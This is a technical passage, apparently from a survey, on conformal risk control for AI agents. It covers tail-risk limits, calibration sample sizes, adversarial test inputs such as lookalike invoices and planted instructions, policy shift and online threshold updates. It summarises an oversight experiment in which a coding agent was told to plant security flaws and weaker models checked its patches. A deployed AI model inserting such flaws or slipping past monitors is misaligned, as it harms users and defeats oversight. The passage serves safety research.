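The budget does restrict severe harm to some extent. Choose a severity c above 0. A request with a loss of c or more adds at least c to the total, and any other request adds at least 0. The expected loss is therefore at least c times the probability of a loss of c or more. If the expected loss is at most α, then

P(L ≥ c) ≤ α / c

By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is at most 0.01, losses of 1 can occur in at most 1% of requests, and losses of 0.1 or more in at most 10%. For losses of 0.01 or more the limit is 100%, so they could occur in every request.

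The average alone implies no stricter limit. An agent reaches the limit if it uses the whole budget and each of its losses is either 0 or exactly c, as the second agent does with c = 1. Minor errors leave less room for severe ones. At τ = 0.4, the office agent's calibration losses total 8.80. That total could include eight wrong payments, but it includes only six because wrong drafts and emails account for the other 2.80.

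Conformal risk control guarantees that the frequency of severe harm is at most α/c when averaged over possible calibration sets, while learn-then-test guarantees that the frequency itself is at most α/c with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Repeated exposure

If each action has a 1% chance of causing severe harm, the chance of at least one severe harm over 20 independent actions is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over 10,000 actions, the expected number of severe harms is 100.

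The expected number stays at 100 even if the actions depend on each other, but the chance of at least one harm can change. For 20 actions, that chance is 1% if errors always occur in all 20 together and 20% if no two ever occur together.

Suppose the owner will accept a 5% chance of any severe harm over 10,000 actions. The chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the chances for each action, so a limit of 0.0005% per action is enough, whether or not the harms are independent. Conformal risk control then needs at least 199,999 calibration cases. A limit per episode covers all the actions in one run, but the same arithmetic applies over many runs.

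### Damage above the cap

Conformal risk control requires an upper limit on the loss, and the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value assumes losses between 0 and 1. For losses without an upper limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only p-values that become valid as the calibration set grows. Real damage may have no upper limit, so the owner has to cap the loss. CASEL does this by counting every consequence above 1 as 1.

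Suppose the owner assigns a loss of 1 to any damage of $20,000 or more. If one action in 100 causes such damage and the rest cause none, the expected loss is 0.01 whether each error costs $20,000 or $2 million. The average damage per action is $200 in the first case and $20,000 in the second. By Markov's inequality, a limit on expected loss also limits how often damage reaches $20,000, but it doesn't limit how far damage exceeds that amount.

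If the owner raises the cap to $2 million, the budget has to fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 to keep the average damage at $200 per action, and the minimum number of calibration cases rises from 99 to 9,999. This minimum grows in proportion to the cap, so without a cap no number of cases is enough. A calibration set can also easily miss rare, costly errors. If an error has a one in 10,000 chance of happening per action, about 90% of calibration sets with 999 cases won't contain it. If that error costs $100 million, it adds $10,000 to the average damage per action.

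A better solution may be to enforce the cap on the payments themselves, for example by having the bank reject any transfer above $20,000. A loss of 1 then covers the most that a single wrong payment can cost, although several together could still cost more.

### A separate budget for severe harm

The simplest way to make severe harm rarer is to choose a smaller α. With α = 0.001, wrong payments can occur in at most 0.1% of requests. But minor errors count toward the same limit. At τ = 0.1, the office agent makes no wrong payments in its 999 calibration cases, yet its ten wrong drafts and two wrong emails rule out this threshold, so the agent has to ask about every request.

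The owner can instead define a second loss, equal to 1 if the agent makes a wrong payment on its own and 0 otherwise. This loss never falls as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control applies to it. With a budget of 0.001, τ = 0.1 passes and the agent asks 599 times. A budget of 0.002 allows one wrong payment in the data, so τ = 0.2 passes and the agent asks 439 times. With the same budget, the weighted loss required τ = 0.1 and 599 help requests because it also counted the minor errors.

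The weighted loss can keep its own limit of 0.01 to cover drafts and emails. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an owner can calibrate several monotone losses separately and use the most cautious resulting threshold. Lowering the threshold never raises any loss, so every limit still holds. Here the highest threshold that meets the limit is 0.4 for the weighted loss and 0.2 for the wrong-payment loss, so the agent uses 0.2.

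The same paper extends conformal risk control to quantiles. A quantile is the level that the loss stays at or below in a chosen share of cases, and in finance it is known as value at risk. Suppose the owner wants the loss to be at most 0.1 in 99.9% of requests, which means it can exceed 0.1 in at most 0.1% of them. To control how often that happens, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply conformal risk control to a new loss, which is 1 when the original loss exceeds the chosen level and 0 otherwise. For the office agent, only wrong payments exceed 0.1, so this is the same calculation as the separate budget for wrong payments.

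A quantile limit treats all losses above the chosen level alike. If the level is 0.1, a loss of 0.2 counts the same as a loss of 1. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that quantiles often underestimate the danger from rare events for this reason, and they recommend averaging the worst losses instead.

### The average of the worst cases

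Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − β share of cases. (This β is unrelated to the measure of instability for non-monotone losses.) With β = 0.9, it is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. This is 0.01 for the agent that always loses 0.01, and 0.1 for the agent that loses 1 in one request out of 100, because a tenth of its worst cases are severe harms and the rest are harmless. The first agent therefore meets a CVaR limit of 0.01, while the second exceeds it.

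CVaR also differs between the two calibration results that have the same average loss. With 999 cases and β = 0.9, it is 0.01 for 900 wrong drafts and 0.09 for nine wrong payments.

A limit on CVaR also restricts how often severe harm occurs. Suppose CVaR is at most α, and let p be the probability of a loss of at least c, where c > α.

1. If p were 1 − β or more, every case in the worst share would have a loss of at least c. CVaR would then be at least c, which is above the limit. So p must be smaller than 1 − β.
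2. All cases with a loss of c or more therefore fit within the worst share. They make up a fraction p / (1 − β) of it, so they add at least p × c / (1 − β) to its average.
3. This average is at most α, which gives

p ≤ α(1 − β) / c

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, losses of 1 can occur in at most 0.1% of requests, compared with 1% under the same limit on the ordinary average. If α is at least c, the limit does not restrict how often a loss of c occurs, because every request could have that loss.

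An ordinary budget of 0.001 gives the same 0.1%, but the two limits treat frequent minor errors differently. The agent that always loses 0.01 meets the CVaR limit even though its average loss is ten times what the ordinary budget allows. CVaR is therefore useful when an owner will accept many small errors but few large ones.

The next table gives both measures for the office agent's calibration data.

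| Threshold τ | Average loss | Average of the worst 10% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.0047 | 0.047 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.0088 | 0.087 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.0131 | 0.126 | 0.91 |

For the first three thresholds, the average of the worst 10% is exactly ten times the ordinary average before rounding. The agent makes errors in fewer than 10% of requests, so the worst 10% includes every error, and the other requests in that group have no loss. Limiting CVaR at β = 0.9 then has the same effect as dividing α by ten. For a fairly accurate agent, CVaR adds something new only when it covers a smaller share of requests, such as the worst 1%.

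### Calibrating a limit on the tail

The averages in the table describe past requests. To limit CVaR for future requests, the owner has to allow for the chance that the calibration data contain fewer severe errors than usual.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, calculate an upper limit for every quantile of the loss, so that all the limits hold together with a chosen confidence. They therefore also limit the average loss, any single quantile and the average of any worst share of losses, even if the owner chooses the measure later. Snell and colleagues suggest that this would help an organization answer questions from regulators.

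Such broad protection can make the limits very loose. The simplest version, which Chen and colleagues use as a comparison, adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the share of cases that might exceed any given loss. With 999 cases and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043. Even if the calibration data contain no losses, 4.3% of future requests might have a loss of 1, so the limit on the average of the worst 10% is 0.43. Snell and colleagues developed a tighter version that focuses on the tail.

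Chen and colleagues target the chosen tail measure directly. They calculate it from the calibration data and add a margin from the normal distribution, as in an ordinary confidence interval. In their experiment, the language model LLaMA 2 7B generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. An automatic score estimated how toxic each response was, and the system could use only responses that scored below a threshold. The loss for a prompt was the highest "human" toxicity rating among the usable responses, so raising the threshold could never lower the loss.

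When 60% of the prompts were used for calibration, the method kept the average loss in the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases within the chosen limits. It also needed fewer generated responses than the versions that bound every quantile. However, the "human" ratings came from another model, and the theorem guarantees the limit only as the number of prompts grows without bound.

The normal approximation fails for harms that are missing from the calibration data. If all 999 of the office agent's losses are 0, their average and estimated spread are both 0, so the upper limit is also 0. The method would then certify any budget, however small. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that losses vary continuously, but an agent that is usually right has many losses of exactly 0.

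Another approach simulates what the calibration data leave unknown. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) points out that the shares of future losses falling between neighbouring calibration losses follow a known distribution, whatever the distribution of the losses. In *Spectral Conformal Risk Control*, Esfeh, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this to limit spectral risk measures, such as the ordinary average and CVaR. These are weighted averages in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. For each candidate setting, the method works as follows.

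1. Sort the n calibration losses and add the highest possible loss, 1, at the end.
2. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. They create n + 1 gaps, and the width of each gap represents a share of future cases.
3. Assume that all cases in a gap have the loss at its upper end, and calculate the risk measure.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. Accept the setting if the result is at most α in at least 95% of draws, with an allowance for the limited number of draws.

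If the office agent has no losses in 999 cases, only the last gap affects the limit. Its width is at most 0.3% in 95% of draws, so the owner can certify a limit of roughly 0.03 on the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. That is much tighter than the 0.43 above, but still three times a budget of 0.01.

The main theorem in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* is too strong, because it allows for unlucky random draws but not for an unlucky calibration set. Suppose wrong payments are the agent's only errors and occur in just over 0.4% of requests. The average loss over the worst 10% of requests is then just over 0.04. About 1.8% of calibration sets with 999 cases contain no wrong payment, and the method would wrongly certify a limit of 0.04 for them. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem allows a failure rate of only 0.1%. The experiments use a more realistic standard, under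 which the true risk should exceed the limit in at most 5% of trials.

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a batch of future cases. The sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into bins. If there are no ties, every way of distributing the future losses among the bins is equally likely, counting only how many fall in each bin. With two calibration cases and two future ones, there are six such ways, so the chance that both future losses exceed both calibration losses is one in six. The method then assigns each future loss the highest value in its bin, as Esfeh and colleagues do.

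Shi and colleagues compared several methods on photographs, using 200 images for calibration and 500 for testing. The loss was the share of objects in an image that the system failed to list. The target was to keep the average of the worst 20% of losses at or below 0.4 with 90% confidence.

| Method | Trials within the limit | Average distance from the limit | Objects listed per image |
|---|---|---|---|
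| Snell and colleagues, tail version | 100% | 0.325 | 6.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 84.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 95.9% | 0.082 | 3.3 |

The method from Snell and colleagues was very cautious. Its average for the worst 20% was about 0.08, a fifth of what the user would have accepted, and it listed twice as many objects as the new method. Part of the apparent shortfall for the method from Chen and colleagues comes from the test. The method limits the true risk, but the test measured risk on 500 images, and that measurement varies by chance. By the normal approximation, a method that held the true risk within the limit exactly 90% of the time would pass this test only about 86% of the time.

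Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether an owner can limit CVaR on average over calibration sets, without choosing δ. A crude method always works: hold the ordinary average to α(1 − β). This keeps CVaR within α because CVaR can't exceed the ordinary average divided by 1 − β. Shi and colleagues propose a less cautious rule, which gave average tail losses of 0.077 to 0.088 in three tests with a limit of 0.1.

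### The cost of a tail limit

Limiting tail loss can make prediction sets much larger. Esfeh and colleagues say their method sometimes gives up a modest amount of efficiency. In one of their tests, an image classifier chose a set of possible labels from 1,000. Standard conformal prediction returned 4.8 labels on average and missed the correct one in 7.2% of cases. With a limit on CVaR at β = 0.9, the average set had 101 labels and the miss rate was 0.5%. A planner that asks for help whenever several options remain would ask far more often with sets this large.

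The size of the increase follows from the type of loss. Miscoverage is always 0 or 1, so as long as misses are rarer than 10%, CVaR at β = 0.9 is ten times the miss rate. The test's CVaR limits of 0.1 and 0.05 therefore allowed miss rates of 1% and 0.5%, while standard conformal prediction had targets of 10% and 5%. The tail limit only made the allowed miss rate ten times smaller, so it would have been fairer to compare it with standard conformal prediction at targets of 1% and 0.5%.

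Esfeh and colleagues also tested a mixture with 95% of the weight on the ordinary average and 5% on the average of the worst 10%. This increased the average set only to 8.8 labels, with a miss rate of 4.2%. But if severe harm occurs in fewer than 10% of cases, the mixture counts each of those cases only 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times as heavily as the ordinary average does, so the highest possible frequency of severe harm falls by only 31%, compared with 90% for CVaR alone.

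In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) apply a spectral risk limit to motion planning around obstacles. A near miss and a serious collision can have different losses in this setting, so a tail limit can do more than lower the allowed average loss.

### How many cases rare harm requires

All of these methods need many cases when severe harm is rare. As with learn-then-test, an owner who has seen no severe harm in n independent cases can certify a rate below r with 95% confidence only if that result would have at most a 5% chance at a true rate of r. That chance is (1 − r)ⁿ, so certifying a rate below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 cases.

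Changing the loss doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. Giving each wrong payment a weight of 100 has no effect on data without any wrong payments. If severe harm occurs at rate r, a rule that certifies the agent whenever n calibration cases contain no severe harm will certify it for a share (1 − r)ⁿ of calibration sets, whichever loss or tail measure the rule uses. To certify that CVaR is at most 0.01 at β = 0.9, the owner has to rule out a 0.1% rate of losses equal to 1, which also takes 2,995 cases.

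The table shows how the requirement grows. The last column assumes that the office agent handles 100 requests a day.

| Rate to certify with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no severe harm | Cases needed with one severe harm | Time to collect the cases with no severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 300 days |
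| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 8 years |

The owner has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after a bad result until the test passes would raise the chance of a false certificate above 5%.

Conformal risk control needs 999 cases for a budget of 0.1%, but finding no severe harm in a single calibration set of that size rules out only rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence.

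Certifying an agent can therefore take far more cases than the agent will handle. To be 95% confident that the chance of any severe harm over the next 10,000 actions is at most 5%, the owner needs about 600,000 cases without severe harm, or 60 for each of those actions.

Choosing which cases to label can help more than choosing a loss. Suppose only payments can cause severe harm, and the owner knows that payments make up at most 10% of requests. Limiting wrong payments to 1% of payments then limits them to at most 0.1% of requests. This takes 299 labelled payments instead of 2,995 labelled requests, although the owner still has to wait for the payments to arrive.

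### Failures provoked on purpose

An owner can create difficult cases instead of waiting for them, for example by giving the agent invoices with lookalike account numbers in a test system where no money moves. A few hundred such invoices may produce more wrong payments than a year of ordinary work. The owner can then check whether the risk score is high when a payment is wrong.

To turn the test results into a rate for real use, the owner has to assume how often lookalike invoices arrive. If the agent handles 299 of them without making a wrong payment on its own, then with 95% confidence its error rate on such invoices is at most 1%. If they make up at most one request in 1,000, they lead to wrong payments in at most one request in 100,000. Showing the same limit with ordinary requests would take 299,572 cases without a wrong payment. But if lookalike invoices make up one request in 100,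 the possible rate is ten times higher, and the owner couldn't tell this from the test results. The limit also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in the test system as in real use.

The calculation covers only errors from lookalike invoices. To combine provoked and ordinary cases, the owner can multiply each loss by its case type's share in real use divided by that type's share in the calibration data, as CORA does for apps. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control keeps its guarantee if these weights are correct and have an upper limit.

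Suppose the owner calibrates on 1,998 cases, half of them provoked, and provoked cases make up one in 1,000 real requests. A provoked case then gets a weight of 0.002 and an ordinary case a weight of 1.998. A wrong payment in an ordinary case has a weighted loss of 1.998, so the smallest usable budget is 1.998/1,999, or about 0.001, the same as with the 999 ordinary cases alone. The provoked cases lower this minimum only if the owner assumes that ordinary requests can't lead to severe harm.

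The guarantee also applies only to the mix of cases that the weights describe. In a test on photographs, *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* gave more weight to images with few labels. The risk exceeded its limit in 2.8% of trials under those weights, but in 85.6% of trials when every image counted equally.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method for adversarial changes to the input. For each real calibration request, the owner runs the agent on a fixed list of variants, such as one with a lookalike account and one with a planted instruction, and records the highest loss. Conformal risk control then limits the average of these highest losses. The limit holds however often the variants occur in real use, so the owner doesn't need to estimate how common provoked cases are. It doesn't cover variants missing from the list. The agent will ask for help more often, and the minimum number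 of real calibration requests stays the same.

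## When the agent or its surroundings change

A conformal threshold keeps its guarantee only while new requests come from the same source as the calibration cases. After deployment, the agent's owner may replace its model, and the people who work with the agent may change their habits. Either change can make the same threshold too permissive.

### How a threshold goes out of date

Suppose the office agent's owner has set τ at 0.2 to meet a budget of 0.005, and then installs a new model that proposes the same actions but halves their risk scores. An action that used to score 0.4 now scores 0.2, so the agent carries it out alone. According to the earlier table, wrong payments rise from one to six in 999 requests, and the average loss from 0.0019 to 0.0088.

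A real replacement would also propose different actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, isolated this effect by changing only the policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) and keeping the same environment and the same model for predicting the results of actions. Under the strongest change, prediction sets calibrated to contain the true result 90% of the time contained it only 55.0% of the time. Weighting each calibration case by how much more often it would occur under the new policy raised this to 91.0%. Weights estimated from data raised it to 90.9%.

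The threshold can also affect the requests that follow. For example, employees may notice that the agent never asks about invoices with an order number and start adding one to every invoice. A risk score that relies on order numbers then no longer separates good invoices from bad ones. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same problem for machines that move among other agents. Engineers calibrate a safety margin on data from a controller that keeps no margin. When the controller starts to keep one, the other agents react differently, and the margin may no longer be right. Recalibrating changes the controller again, which *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

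*Performative Risk Control* (2025) looks for the least cautious threshold that keeps risk within budget on the data that threshold itself produces. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead changes the policy gradually. It treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data, and adds an allowance for the shift that the next policy will cause. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that if repeated retraining eventually settles into a stable state, calibrating close to that state reduces coverage only slightly. The reduction grows with the distance from that state and with how strongly people react to the system.

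If the owner can judge an action without carrying it out, a new model needs only a new calibration. The owner runs the model on old requests and labels the actions it proposes. But some harms appear only after the agent acts, and a log of the old agent's episodes doesn't show what would have followed a different action. In that case, the owner would have to let the new model act before anyone has tested it in order to collect calibration data.

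### Using a safe policy's data to limit a new one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) calibrates a new policy with data from an old policy known to be safe. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond to a new action, but it can compute how likely each policy was to choose any action in the data.

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the safe policy chooses action a, and π₁(a) the probability under the new one. The method limits the ratio π₁(a)/π₀(a) to a maximum of ρ, which gives a policy between the two:

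π(a) = min(π₁(a), ρ × π₀(a)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small enough ρ gives the safe policy, and a large enough ρ gives the new one.

Suppose the office agent can draft an invoice's payment for approval, pay the account on file or pay the account printed on the invoice. For every invoice, the safe policy chooses these actions with probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%. A new, faster policy chooses them with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, also for every invoice. The owner has records of 1,000 invoices handled under the safe policy. In 20 of them the agent paid the printed account, and two of those payments were wrong, each with a loss of 1. There were no other errors.

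To estimate the risk at a given ρ, the owner weights each past invoice by the probability of its action under the limited policy divided by that action's probability under the safe policy. The owner then applies the weighted test that CORA uses for a new mix of apps. The last column of the table shows the test's weighted average loss, including the allowance for the new case. This average must be at most α.

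| Maximum ratio ρ | Draft for approval | Pay account on file | Pay printed account | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 0.00997 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 0.0112 |
| 10 (new policy) | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 0.0297 |

With a budget of 0.01, the owner starts at the safe policy, raises ρ until the test fails, and keeps the last value that passed, which is 2. This reduces requests for approval from 80% of invoices to a third. The order matters because risk may rise and fall as ρ increases, so a less cautious policy could pass by luck.

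The limited policy needs no further training. The agent draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability ρ × π₀(a)/π₁(a), or always if this is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At ρ = 2, it always accepts a draft, accepts a payment to the account on file 60% of the time and accepts a payment to the printed account 20% of the time, so it averages about 1.7 draws per invoice.

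Bolder policies also need more data. Even if both wrong payments had been correct, the weighted average at ρ = 10 would be 0.0099, because so few past invoices show what happens when the agent pays a printed account.

### What the guarantee requires

The expected loss under the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much ρ changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, an average change of 1% raises the limit to about 0.02, twice the budget. The method therefore promises the budget itself only if the choice of ρ hardly depends on any single case.

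The safe policy must already be within the budget, and both policies must give some probability to the same actions. The agent must also be able to compute those probabilities. When it can't, Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratios from data, as Mittal and Gupta did. After several updates, the exact weights take too much computation because they depend on every possible order of the past cases. The experiments replace them with an approximation that treats all past data as coming from one mixture of the earlier policies, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the tested procedure.

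The kinds of incoming requests must also stay the same. The method corrects for changes in the agent's behavior but not for employees who start writing their invoices differently. Long tasks are difficult for a similar reason, because each action affects the next situation. The owner could weight complete episodes instead, but an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of only 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 117.

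### Tests with generous budgets

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on three kinds of task:

- A program chose which data records to learn from, and some choices broke an artificial constraint. With a budget of 0.2, the method kept violations at the target on three data sets while the program's predictions improved.
- A small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecular design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became unusable. With budgets above 0.6, results were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.
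- A standard optimizer searched a two-dimensional area with unknown forbidden regions. With a budget of 0.4, the method stayed well below the limit at all three settings tested, while the optimizer alone exceeded it.

These budgets are 20 to 60 times the office agent's 0.01, and each violation was a simulated failure, not an injury or a lost payment. The tests provide good evidence that the method can control a changing policy, but little evidence about rare, severe harm.

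A fourth experiment used small budgets, from 0.005 to 0.1, but tested only the search from cautious to bold, with no change of policy. The system removed doubtful claims from medical answers, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This loss isn't monotone, because a stricter filter can remove true claims as well as false ones. The search kept the loss within every budget and retained at least as many true claims as learn-then-test or the method that takes the running maximum of each case's loss. The search is equivalent to taking the running maximum of the average loss, and the new theorem covers it with limited data, again with an extra term for instability.

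### Changing the threshold after every loss

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid assumptions about where the data come from. Their method needs no calibration set. After each decision, the agent observes its loss ℓ and changes the threshold:

new τ = τ + η × (α − ℓ)

Here α is the target average loss, and η is a step size the owner chooses. The threshold falls after a loss above the target and rises after a loss below it.

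The method works only if enough caution eventually leads to low losses. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decisions "eventually safe" if there is a value τ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever the threshold stays at or below τ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α. A robot close to a pedestrian may need several steps to get away, so K can be more than 1. If all the office agent's risk scores are above 0 and people never approve a wrong action, K is 1 and τ_safe is 0, because the agent asks about everything when the threshold is at or below 0 and so has no loss.

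Under this condition, and with a starting threshold τ₁ no lower than τ_safe − η, the average loss after t steps (once t is at least K) is at most

α + ((τ₁ − τ_safe)/η + K) / t

The proof adds up all the changes to the threshold. After t steps, the total loss equals the target, αt, plus the overall fall in the threshold divided by η. This limits how far the loss can exceed the target, because the threshold can't fall far below τ_safe, where losses are low. The argument doesn't depend on how the requests arise, so it holds if the model changes, if employees react to the agent, or even if an attacker chooses the requests.

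With τ₁ = 0.2, η = 0.05 and a target of 0.01, the office agent's total loss after t requests is at most 0.01t + 5. So its average loss per request is at most 0.015 over the first 1,000 requests and 0.0105 over the first 10,000.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the update in simulations. A robot set the speed of a conveyor belt, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs, its average failure rate stayed within the target, and it performed about as well as a system that knew the right speed in advance. A trading program kept its yearly losses at the 25% limit even when its forecasts were slightly worse than chance, but it then earned poor returns.

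In another test, a robot crossed a busy square from a recorded video while trying to stay at least two meters from the nearest person on average. With the new method, it arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three larger step sizes. At the smallest step size it collided, even though its average distance from the nearest person in that run was 3.3 meters. Planners that steered around conformal prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting.

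### An online setting for an agent's caution

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same update to decide how much an agent should defer to other models that check its work. Each checker scores every proposed action and a safe default. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

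usefulness − λ × Δ

After each step, λ changes by η × (ℓ − α), so it rises when the loss ℓ is above the target α. A higher λ means more caution.

In one test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. In about half of the problems, the agent was told to include a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model checked each patch in ten separate calls. The table shows the published percentages converted to counts.

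| Target rate of flawed patches | Flawed patches allowed by the target | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safe default | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 39 |
| 5% | 15 | 15 | 43 |
| 10% | 30 | 29 | 46 |
| 20% | 60 | 51 | 53 |
| No limit | – | 165 | 87 |

The measured rates followed the targets closely, but each increase in the target added more flawed patches than solved problems. Some solved problems may also have flawed patches, because a patch only had to pass the project's ordinary tests to count as a solution. In a text-based game with ethical choices, the rates of avoidable violations were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, compared with 21.5% without a limit.

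### Irreversible harm

With a target of 0.01, a wrong payment, which has a loss of 1, lowers the threshold by 0.99η, and each harmless step raises it by 0.01η. Whatever the step size, it takes 99 harmless steps to make up for a wrong payment and nine to make up for a wrong email. A wrong draft has a loss equal to the target, so it doesn't change the threshold. Requests for help count as harmless steps, so the agent can return to its old threshold after 99 requests without handling any payment correctly on its own.

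This works well for drafts, because the owner can accept some bad ones while the agent adjusts. But the update responds only after a loss. If the payment is irreversible, a lower threshold may prevent the next mistake but can't recover the money. The limit also applies to an average over time, so it barely constrains early losses. In the example above, a limit of 0.01t + 5 on the total loss doesn't rule out a wrong payment on each of the first five requests.

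The most cautious start only postpones the problem. If the owner sets τ₁ at −0.05, one step below τ_safe, the limit no longer includes the extra 5, and the average loss never exceeds 0.01. The agent asks about the first 100 requests, because the threshold takes that long to climb back to 0, but after that it can make a wrong payment.

A long harmless period also makes the agent act on riskier requests without asking. After 1,000 requests without a loss, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If an attacker then sends false invoices with low enough risk scores, the agent could make 15 wrong payments in a row before it started asking about every request, compared with five from a threshold of 0.2. The owner can prevent this rise by capping the threshold at 0.2. The long-run limit still holds, because the proof requires only that the threshold never rises by more than the update allows.

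The limit weakens further when the agent learns of losses late. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D to the limit on total loss. If the firm discovers wrong payments after ten days and the agent handles 100 requests a day, D is 1,000, and the limit provides no protection for roughly the first 1,000 requests.

Other online methods set different limits but still allow some harm. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) limits both the average cost of violations and how often they occur, and explicitly permits occasional ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) limits the average loss among the answers a system releases. With high probability, this limit holds at every moment, not only in the long run. Its margin for error shrinks as the system releases more answers.

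Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. The office agent's owner could let the threshold for drafts adjust online and require approval for every irreversible payment. Approval can stop the first wrong payment if the person notices the error, whereas the online update changes nothing until that payment has gone wrong.
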